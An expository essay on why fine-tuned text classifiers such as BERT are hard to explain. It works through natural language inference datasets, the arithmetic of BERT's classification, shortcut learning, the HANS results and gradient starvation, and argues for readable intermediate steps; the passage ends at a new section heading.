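# Why end-to-end fine-tuned language models are hard to explain, and how shortcut learning motivates readable intermediate steps

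## How fine-tuned text classifiers are trained and tested

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" or "harmless", or "written by a person" or "written by a machine". Since about 2018, the usual way to build an accurate classifier has been to take a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned patterns of word use from billions of words of text, and train it further on examples of the task. End-to-end fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using pairs of texts and labels, with no supervision of the steps in between. The resulting classifier outputs a label without giving a reason for it.

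### Natural language inference

Much of the research on whether such classifiers understand what they classify uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis sentence. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected examples for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by showing about 2,500 online workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

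Their dataset, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 such pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Nie, Williams and colleagues built ANLI, described in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by having people write hypotheses that fooled a then-current model.

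NLI is an appealing test of understanding because it requires little else. A translation system has to produce fluent sentences as well as understand the original, while an NLI system only has to pick one of three labels. Williams and colleagues argued that the only hard part left is extracting the meanings of the sentences. If they are right, a high NLI score is evidence of understanding, but their argument holds only if there is no easier way to find the correct labels.

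### One sentence pair through the network

Most fine-tuned classifiers still follow the pattern of BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described the steps in *BERT*, and the pair about the dogs and the animals can serve as the input.

The program first cuts both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It joins them into one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between the sentences. Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. That vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for the sentence it belongs to and one for its position.

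The sequence passes through 12 layers (24 in the larger version). Each layer has the two-part design of the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The first part, self-attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplication with learned matrices. It compares each query with every key and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

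Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of a key vector, and softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. In this way the vector at "animals" can take in something from the vector at "dogs". A layer of the smaller BERT runs twelve of these operations side by side. The second part is a feed-forward unit, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the original Transformer its formula is

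FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The layer adds the output of each part to its input, rescales the sum and passes it on.

After the last layer there is one vector per token, and the classifier uses only the one at the opening marker. Call it h. Attention has connected that position to all the others in every layer, so h can hold information about the whole pair. Which information it holds depends on training, and Devlin and colleagues remarked that before fine-tuning the vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentences at all. A last linear layer turns h into a probability for each label:

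p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row for each label, so NLI requires 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, and b adds three more (Devlin and colleagues leave b out of their formula). The rest of the network, about 110 million weights, comes from pretraining. The model predicts the label with the highest probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wh + b comes to 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier's answer is entailment. Training compares the probabilities with the label in the dataset by means of the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

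L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over N training examples, xᵢ is a sentence pair, yᵢ is its label, and θ stands for all the weights, old and new. The example contributes a loss of 0.41 if entailment is the correct label, or 2.41 if contradiction is. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. Devlin and colleagues did this in batches of 32 examples, going through the training data three times.

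The human judgement enters this procedure only through the correct label. The derivative of an example's loss with respect to each of the three scores is the predicted probability for that label, with one subtracted if the label is correct. For this sentence pair, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. These three numbers and the state of the network determine every change that the pair causes in the 110 million weights. The loss has no term for the facts that dogs are animals or that a field is outdoors. Any network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.67 has a loss of 0.41 on this pair, whether or not it represents those facts.

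### What a test score measures

Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of test examples they label correctly, and compared with chance. On ANLI, where the three labels appear equally often in the test set, guessing gives 33%. Always answering with the most common label gives 34.3% on SNLI and about 36% on MNLI. The larger BERT model reached 86.7% on MNLI in 2018, about fifty points above chance and 4.6 points above the previous best system.

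A gap of that size shows that the classifier has learned something that goes with the labels, but it doesn't show what, because researchers usually collect one dataset and split it at random, so the training and test examples follow the same distribution. Bowman and colleagues put each photo caption in only one part of SNLI, so the test premises are new, but they collected all the hypotheses in the same way, under the same instructions. Williams and colleagues kept five of MNLI's ten genres out of the training set, and BERT scored 85.9% on those genres, a drop of less than a point. But the same group of 387 people wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres to similar prompts, so the unfamiliar genres test the classifier on new subject matter more than on new writing habits.

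*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location.

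The point holds for any rules and any data. On a given distribution, the accuracies of two rules f and g cannot differ by more than the share of cases in which the rules disagree:

|acc(f) − acc(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If shape and location always point to the same answer in the test set, both rules get the same score. A larger test set drawn the same way makes the score more precise but doesn't help tell the rules apart. Geirhos and colleagues call the location rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data drawn the same way, but fails when the accidental pattern it relies on is absent.

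### Steps a person can read

Looking inside a BERT-style classifier reveals only vectors between the input sentences and the label. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) observed in *Gated Concept Adapters* that, in toxicity and emotion classifiers, the individual coordinates of these vectors do not correspond to stable evidence that people can understand. Nothing in the training loss would make them do so.

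A classifier could instead answer a few questions first, then compute the label from those answers alone. For the dogs in the field, the questions might be whether dogs are animals, whether a field is outdoors, and whether the hypothesis adds anything that the premise leaves open. A person could check each answer, correct a wrong one and see whether the label changed. An inspectable intermediate representation is human-readable output, like these answers, that the system must go through to reach its decision. Ranjbar and colleagues built one version, a concept bottleneck, in which the label depends on a small set of concept scores.

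### Fine-tuned classifiers in 2026

Fine-tuned classifiers are still used in the age of chatbots, most visibly to detect AI-written text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, is a neural classifier trained end to end on human and machine text, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Its competitor Pangram works similarly. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) described training a Transformer on human documents and machine-written counterparts with closely matching content, so that subject matter would do little to distinguish the two. For their benchmark, they also removed emojis and standardized spaces and quotation marks to stop detectors from relying on formatting. Developers of such systems therefore already guard against the accidental clues they can think of.

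The journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools for assessing submissions, and Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, reported that the detector has been credited with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. False accusations appear to be rare. In a test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts and missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes Pangram's output as a label, a score and a confidence for each stretch of text. None of these explains why the text was flagged, so a wrongly accused author has little to argue with. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues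 (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, noted that the strongest detectors are opaque in this way, and that detectors built on transparent features such as punctuation and function words do much worse.

Content moderation is the other large use. Tone Check, a feature of Wikipedia's editing software, uses a BERT model to flag biased wording, and a task page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the software's planning site, sets out plans to extend it to more wikis. Perspective API, a machine-learning moderation service that publishers and platforms have used for online conversations, is shutting down, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

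An alternative to fine-tuning is to prompt a large language model, which means describing the task and the labels in words and letting the model answer, with no change to its weights. A user can also ask the model for its reasons, but those may not be what produced the label. Prompting is flexible but expensive at scale. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on four standard datasets. The fine-tuned models did about as well or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

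Newer prompted models have narrowed the difference in cost, but a gap in accuracy remains. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer and needs no training, on 46 test sets from recent research papers. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the original paper's method on 12 of them. On the 38 test sets where the original method had trained on the task's own labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4.

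They most often attributed the shortfall to annotation conventions that the label names do not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, whereas 150 have it in the dataset. The diagnosis is partly a matter of judgement, and writing the conventions into the prompts raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. But it is consistent with how fine-tuning works, because the loss function rewards a model for matching the labels. The model can therefore learn an unwritten rule if the labels reflect it, and it can learn an accidental pattern in the dataset in the same way.

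This is the starting point of an argument for a different kind of classifier, one whose decisions pass through intermediate steps that a person can read and check. The argument has four premises:

1. A model trained only on labels supplies no account of its decisions.
2. A high test score does not separate a shortcut from the intended ability.
3. Post hoc explanations, which people compute for an already trained model that was not built to give one, do not reliably separate them either.
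4. A readable step that the decision must pass through does separate them.

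## Why training on labels alone leaves a decision unexplained

It is almost trivially true that the output of a model trained on labels doesn't explain its decision, since a label and some probabilities are not reasons. Whether the training leaves anything inside the network that a person could read as a reason depends on what we require of an explanation.

### What an explanation has to do

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that researchers often confused. A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the model's decision. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect how the program reached that prediction. If the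 explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

People's approval of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it is faithful, and neither does their success in using it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation.

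An explanation can cover one decision or the model as a whole. Suppose a network answers "entailment" for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Explaining that decision means stating what about this pair led the network to its answer, and what change to the sentences would have led to a different one. A description of the whole model might be that it tends to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. That could be true in general and still irrelevant here, where the sentences share only the word "are". An author wrongly flagged by a detector needs an explanation of that one decision, while a journal choosing a detector has more use for the general description. The rest of this section focuses on single decisions.

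### The loss leaves the inner steps open

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, pointed out that we can infer little about how a model predicts the next word from the fact that it was trained to do so. They used this point against the view that such models can only have learned shallow word statistics, and argued that crude and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in one model. A classifier trained on labels could likewise contain either kind of mechanism, or both, since only its output probabilities enter the loss.

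A small example shows how much the loss leaves open. Suppose the final vector h has two coordinates instead of BERT's 768, and b is zero. For the sentences about the dogs, let h = (2, 1), and let the rows of W be (1, 0) for entailment, (0, 1) for neutral and (0, 0) for contradiction. The scores Wh are then 2, 1 and 0, as before. A natural reading is that the first coordinate is evidence for entailment and the second is evidence for neutral.

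Now take an invertible matrix A, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its inverse has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). Replace h by Ah, and W by WA⁻¹. The vector for the dogs becomes (3, 1), and the rows of the new weight matrix are (½, ½), (½, −½) and (0, 0). The scores are

- entailment: ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2
- neutral: ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1
- contradiction: 0

They haven't changed, and they cannot change for any other input either, because

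(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

for every h. But the natural description of the coordinates is now different. The first one raises entailment and neutral equally, so it looks like evidence against contradiction, while the second separates entailment from neutral. Both descriptions make sense, and the loss is the same under both. Even the question of whether two inputs look alike at a given unit has no fixed answer. A sentence pair with h = (0, 3) has a first coordinate of 0 in the original network, where the dogs have 2. In the altered network, both have 3.

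A real network has to produce Ah with its own weights, and it can't always do so. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that don't alter what a network computes. Any invertible matrix works between two linear layers, but a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately rules out most of them. For the vector (1, −1), applying max(0, x) from the Transformer's feed-forward unit and then A gives (1, 1), but applying A first gives (0, 2). A programmer can still reorder the units across either max(0, x) or tanh, multiply them by positive numbers across max(0, x), and flip their signs across tanh, but can't mix them freely.

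The vectors that pass from one layer to the next can be changed in more ways without changing the model's function, because the layers read and write them through weight matrices. If the layers rescale each vector only by dividing it by its overall size, a method called RMSNorm, then according to *ARO* (2026) one can rotate the vectors, along with every matrix that reads or writes them, and leave the function exactly unchanged. BERT's rescaling also subtracts the mean and treats each coordinate separately, so fewer rotations leave its function unchanged.

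Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried such rotations on a language model with 200 million weights, and its loss barely changed. The model also learned just as well when they built random rotations into it before training. Yet in a typical layer of a trained model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had unusually large values, which shouldn't happen if training chose the coordinates at random. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size for each weight separately, so a coordinate may stand out because of how the algorithm updates the weights.

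None of this destroys information. In the toy example, the difference between entailment and neutral is still there after the change, but along a different direction. A person could find that direction by experiment, but label training gives no indication of which directions to look for or what they mean.

### More features than units

Many neurons in the feed-forward unit don't stand for one thing, even though the nonlinear function there keeps the coordinates fixed. A single neuron in a language model may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. This is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation, though disputed, is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

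Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Suppose dogs, weather and negation correspond to three directions at equal angles: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. If the text mentions only dogs, the measurements are 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, and max(0, x) turns the negative values into zeros, which gives the right answer. If the text contains both weather and negation, the vectors add up to (−1, 0), and each of the two features measures 0.5 instead of 1. Such errors matter little if the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so it is impossible to tell from its value alone which of them the text contained.

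Neurons can still be useful units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, chooses between verb forms such as "have" and "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the researchers held the other neurons at their average values. Explanations using neuron values just after the nonlinear function were about a hundred times smaller than those using the feed-forward layer's output vectors, as one would expect if only the neuron values have meaningful coordinates.

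That is a good result for a narrow contrast. The sentences came from four templates, and the researchers knew in advance that the answer should depend on whether the subject was singular or plural. Nobody can specify the relevant contrast for "There are animals outdoors" with the same confidence. The researchers also found the 200 neurons by searching the model after training, so the finding shows only that people can sometimes construct an explanation afterwards.

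### A hundred classifiers with one score

A classifier's architecture, pretrained weights, training data and loss do not fully explain its decisions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the same training examples three times. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

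The researchers first gave the classifiers the usual kind of test, using 9,815 sentence pairs that the MNLI project had collected in the same way as the training data. The 100 classifiers performed almost identically, all scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Every run got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set that includes pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels into one, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

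| Pair (the second sentence does not follow) | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
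| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Some runs never detected when swapping a sentence's subject and object changed its meaning, while others detected it in most cases. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes the better runs as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. It also reports a finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of good solutions separated by worse ones. The runs had settled on different solutions rather than noisy variations of a common one.

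Two of these classifiers can give the same correct label to an ordinary sentence pair for different reasons, one because of who did what to whom and the other because of which words occur. They share the same architecture, data and loss, so describing these can't explain why a particular classifier gave its answer. However, only one of the six main HANS categories, the one in the table, showed such a wide spread, and the runs behaved much alike on typical MNLI pairs.

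*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on small transformers, that separately trained networks with the same architecture compute the same function in rotated coordinates, and that researchers can learn the rotation from a single batch of inputs. If this were true in general, an explanation of one network would carry over to the others. It can't be true of the hundred BERTs, because a change of coordinates never alters an output, and their outputs on swapped subjects and objects range from always wrong to mostly right.

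### What fine-tuning changes

Comparing a fine-tuned network with its pretrained version and reading only the differences is easier than reading the whole network. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* and found that most of the change was near the output. When they froze the lower layers, accuracy held up as long as the last two layers could still change. A version of BERT cut down to three layers did about as well on MNLI as the full network, which suggests that most of the sentence pairs don't require deep processing.

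Merchant and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract grammatical and semantic information from BERT's internal vectors. After MNLI fine-tuning, the probes' scores on eight kinds of information fell by between 0.2 and 2.2 points. The score for semantic roles, roughly who did what to whom, fell 0.4 points from 93. So the information a model needs to handle "The senators mentioned the artist" survives fine-tuning, even though many of the hundred BERTs failed on such sentences. Merchant and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned model may retain linguistic information without always using it. A probe can therefore show that the network contained information that would justify a decision, but not that the network used it.

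Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found a similarly modest rearrangement, in which fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original layout. Newer work suggests that a modest change may not be a simple one. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 2,000 MNLI examples and compared its internal vectors before and after. In a late layer, the two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The similarity of these features was only 0.56.

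Chopra takes the drop as evidence of a real change in the model's representations. Some of it may come from the autoencoder, which learned its dictionary from the original model and may fit the fine-tuned one less well. A feature can also switch on or off when the underlying vector moves only slightly. Still, the comparison shows that a small overall change may not be small when measured in the features a person would want to use to explain a decision.

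The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most to the model's output. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four language models, the largest with seven billion, on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated the importance of each internal connection by how much corrupting its input would worsen the output. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most.

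This makes sense if fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities that a model already has. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a dominant view and cites evidence that about a thousand examples can be enough. That evidence concerns models that learn to follow instructions, and may not carry over fully to classifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. To the extent that it does, the network learned most of the steps behind a label while predicting words, before it saw any labels, and examining only the changes made by fine-tuning would miss those steps.

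A model can also come to rely on different evidence with little change in its accuracy. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) trained two small classifiers on data in which 80% of the examples contained an artificial marker that matched the correct label. By a standard estimate of each word's importance, the classifiers came to rely on the marker. Their accuracy on text without markers was still above 83%, two to five points lower than after training on clean data, so accuracy alone gave little reason to suspect the problem. The paper's report that importance scores settled by the third of five passes through the data in every experiment is weak evidence that they stabilized. The threshold for "settled" was the median change over the run, and with five passes any steadily falling curve crosses it at the third.

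### Every weight is open to inspection

Anyone who has a fine-tuned classifier's weights can follow every step from the sentences to the label, and the resulting record would be perfectly faithful. But for the two short sentences about the dogs, which come to about 16 tokens, the smaller BERT carries out roughly 1.4 billion multiplications. A person who checked one every second, day and night, would need more than forty years.

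Even after checking every product, this person wouldn't know whether the answer depended on "dogs" or on "field", or what would have happened if the hypothesis had mentioned cats. To find out, they could change the word and redo the calculation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* makes a similar point about trained networks in general: researchers know the mathematics exactly, but not why those operations result in the behaviour they see.

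A useful explanation has to leave things out. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that it will therefore misdescribe the model on some inputs, and that researchers can nearly always find a counterexample to any method that claims strict faithfulness. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. On this view, the complete record of the arithmetic is fully faithful but almost useless, and the 200 neurons for verb agreement give a less faithful but more useful explanation.

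The objection is right that the lack of an explanation at the end of training need not be permanent. Because the weights are open to inspection, researchers can copy a network, change one part and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. But the first premise is only that training on labels doesn't supply an explanation. The third premise concerns whether people can reliably construct one afterwards. Access to the weights makes little practical difference to an author whom a commercial detector has flagged, since outsiders usually don't have it.

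### People cannot fully explain themselves either

Another objection is that it is unfair to demand a more accurate explanation from a classifier than from a person. People often sincerely give reasons that did not produce their choices, and no one asks a human moderator for a record of their brain activity.

This is a sound argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, but the reasons people give can be useful even when they didn't cause the decision. A moderator who removes a post can cite a rule and the sentence that broke it. Even if the moderator really acted out of irritation, the writer can check that justification against the post and dispute it. A classifier trained on labels alone provides neither the cause of its decision nor a justification for it.

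People are also easier to predict without knowing how they process language. McCoy and colleagues observed that humans tend to arrive at similar rules of language despite hearing very different sentences as children, whereas their hundred BERTs arrived at different rules from the same data. We can be confident that a fluent English speaker can tell who mentioned whom. That confidence would often have been misplaced with the hundred BERTs, and their scores on ordinary sentences did not reveal the problem.

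The objection is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy. If people's stated reasons can differ from what actually moved them, a model's readable intermediate steps might differ from what produced its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against accepting without evidence that a model is interpretable by design. Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, until experiments cast doubt on whether those weights show what a model relied on. Readable steps have to pass the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation.

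## What a shortcut is, and why training finds it

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Hans also needed a questioner who knew the answer. Without realizing it, questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop at that point. In an ordinary performance, watching the questioner produced the same number of taps as doing the sum, so more ordinary performances would not have revealed which one Hans was doing.

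A rule that fits the training examples but fails on new ones drawn the same way is overfitted. A shortcut, like the location rule for the stars and moons, fails only when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues contrast it with the rule that people intended the model to learn, which still works then. Let P be the distribution of the training and test data, Q a different distribution, and g the intended rule. A rule f is a shortcut if

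acc_P(f) is high, acc_Q(g) is high, and acc_Q(f) is low

The condition on g rules out unfair tests, such as pictures of white noise, for which any image classifier will give meaningless answers but no intended rule does better. The condition also makes the definition depend on what people want. If someone wanted to sort the stars and moons by location, classifying them by shape would be the shortcut.

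### Artefacts, correlations, memory and knowledge

An annotation artefact is a pattern that the writers of a dataset left in it, such as a habit of using "not" to make a contradiction. It is a property of the data that a given model may or may not exploit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned to tell stars from moons by location, even though their locations differed in the pictures.

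Shortcuts can also arise when annotators have no bad habits. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

A spurious correlation is a statistical relation between a feature and a label, but researchers disagree about what makes it spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three definitions in use: a correlation that exists for no good reason, one that doesn't carry over to new contexts, and any correlation between a single word and a label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish them by how they arise. The label may produce the feature,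 as when a worker who has to write a contradiction uses "not". A hidden cause may influence both, as the hospital does with the metal token and the rate of pneumonia. Or the selection of examples may create the link. If a website publishes a review only when the film is famous or the verdict is favourable, all its reviews of obscure films will be favourable.

Memorization differs from shortcut learning in that a model that saw the test items during training can recall their answers, but this won't help with new items, while a shortcut also works on new items that come from the same process. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, derived a test from this difference. It applies when a model still answers correctly after researchers delete some of the words. A model that is recalling answers should then do better on items from its training data, while one that is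 using a shortcut should do worse once the deleted words include the cue.

Background knowledge differs from a shortcut in that the regularity behind it holds outside the dataset, but the two are easy to confuse because both let a model answer without using everything in the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of asking who is president of the United States. Without further context, a sensible reader names the current president, though the answer changes if the text is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. They consider such fallback answers essential to understanding language, since most texts leave much unsaid.

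### How the loss loses interest

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, split equally between two labels, and each item contains a cue that points to one of the labels. The cue points to the correct label for 900 items and the wrong one for 100. A model that could work out the meaning of the text would label all 1,000 correctly.

Each item pushes the model to raise the score of its correct label, with a strength of one minus the probability the model already gives that label. An untrained model gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the model learns only the cue, the loss is lowest when it gives a probability of 0.9 to the label the cue indicates.

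| Stage | Items | Probability of correct label | Push per item | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 900 with cue right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 450 |
| Untrained | 100 with cue wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Cue learned | 900 with cue right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Cue learned | 100 with cue wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90 |

At that point the two groups push the cue's weight in opposite directions with equal force, so it stops changing. Both groups still push the model to learn the meaning, but their combined push has fallen from 500 to 180. The 900 ordinary items have lost four fifths of their influence. The 100 exceptions each push nine times as hard as an ordinary item, so they supply half of the remaining pressure to learn anything besides the cue. If the cue were right for all 1,000 items, the total push would fall to 10 by the time the model gave the correct labels a probability of 0.99.

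The model can still learn the cue first, because some features are easier to use than others. At the start, the meaning has a push of 500 behind it, and the cue has only 450 minus 50, or 400. But if the cue enters the model as a number ten times as large, its weight changes ten times as fast for the same push, and each change in the weight has ten times the effect on the score. The cue's influence then initially grows 80 times as fast as the meaning's (100 × 400 against 500). Something similar is plausible for language, where a classifier can detect the word "not" directly but has to combine many words to work out whether one sentence follows from another.

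Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 items of 300 numbers each. One number was a cue that was right about 90% of the time, multiplied by ten. Another always gave the correct label, and the other 298 were random noise. The model learned to classify every training item correctly. But on test data where the cue was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data, although it could have reached 100% by using only the number that always gave the correct label.

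The model had dealt with the exceptions by fitting their noise. One way to do this is to multiply the noise of each of the 100 exceptions by its label (1 or −1), add up the results, and use the sums as weights. Each exception's own noise is included in the sums, which moves its score by about 298 in the right direction. For the ordinary items, the products largely cancel out, leaving a random shift of typically 173 in either direction. With suitable scaling, these weights can therefore correct the exceptions without spoiling the rest. They don't help with new exceptions, which have new noise, and the model got only about 30% of those right.

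Puli and colleagues trace this preference to the training method. When a linear model can classify every training item correctly, gradient training on the cross-entropy loss tends towards the smallest weights that keep every item on the correct side of the decision boundary by at least a minimum margin. For the 900 ordinary items, a small weight on a large cue is enough. If the training objective instead required the same margin for every item, the only solution in this problem would be to use the perfect feature, so the data allowed the shortcut without forcing it.

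The linear model also matters for the case for readable steps, because it learned the shortcut despite being readable. It has only 300 weights, and the cue has its own input, so anyone who knew what the inputs meant could have found the shortcut by reading the weights.

In neural networks, the loss of pressure to learn later features is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), demonstrates it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line possible, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, another optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting didn't change this.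 The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can weaken a network's response to another, though the proof covers only extremely wide networks with two classes and two features.

It is less certain how far this applies to fine-tuned language models. Puli and colleagues chose the factor of ten themselves, and nobody knows the corresponding number for "not" in BERT. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that reading-comprehension models picked up a shortcut within the first few training iterations, as the account predicts. But it also cites evidence that fine-tuning for longer can greatly improve performance on unfamiliar data, so a rule that a model learns early need not be the one it ends up with. Starvation can even be useful if the dominant feature is just as reliable in later use, because ignoring the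 weaker features protects the model from overfitting.

### Should a single word predict the label?

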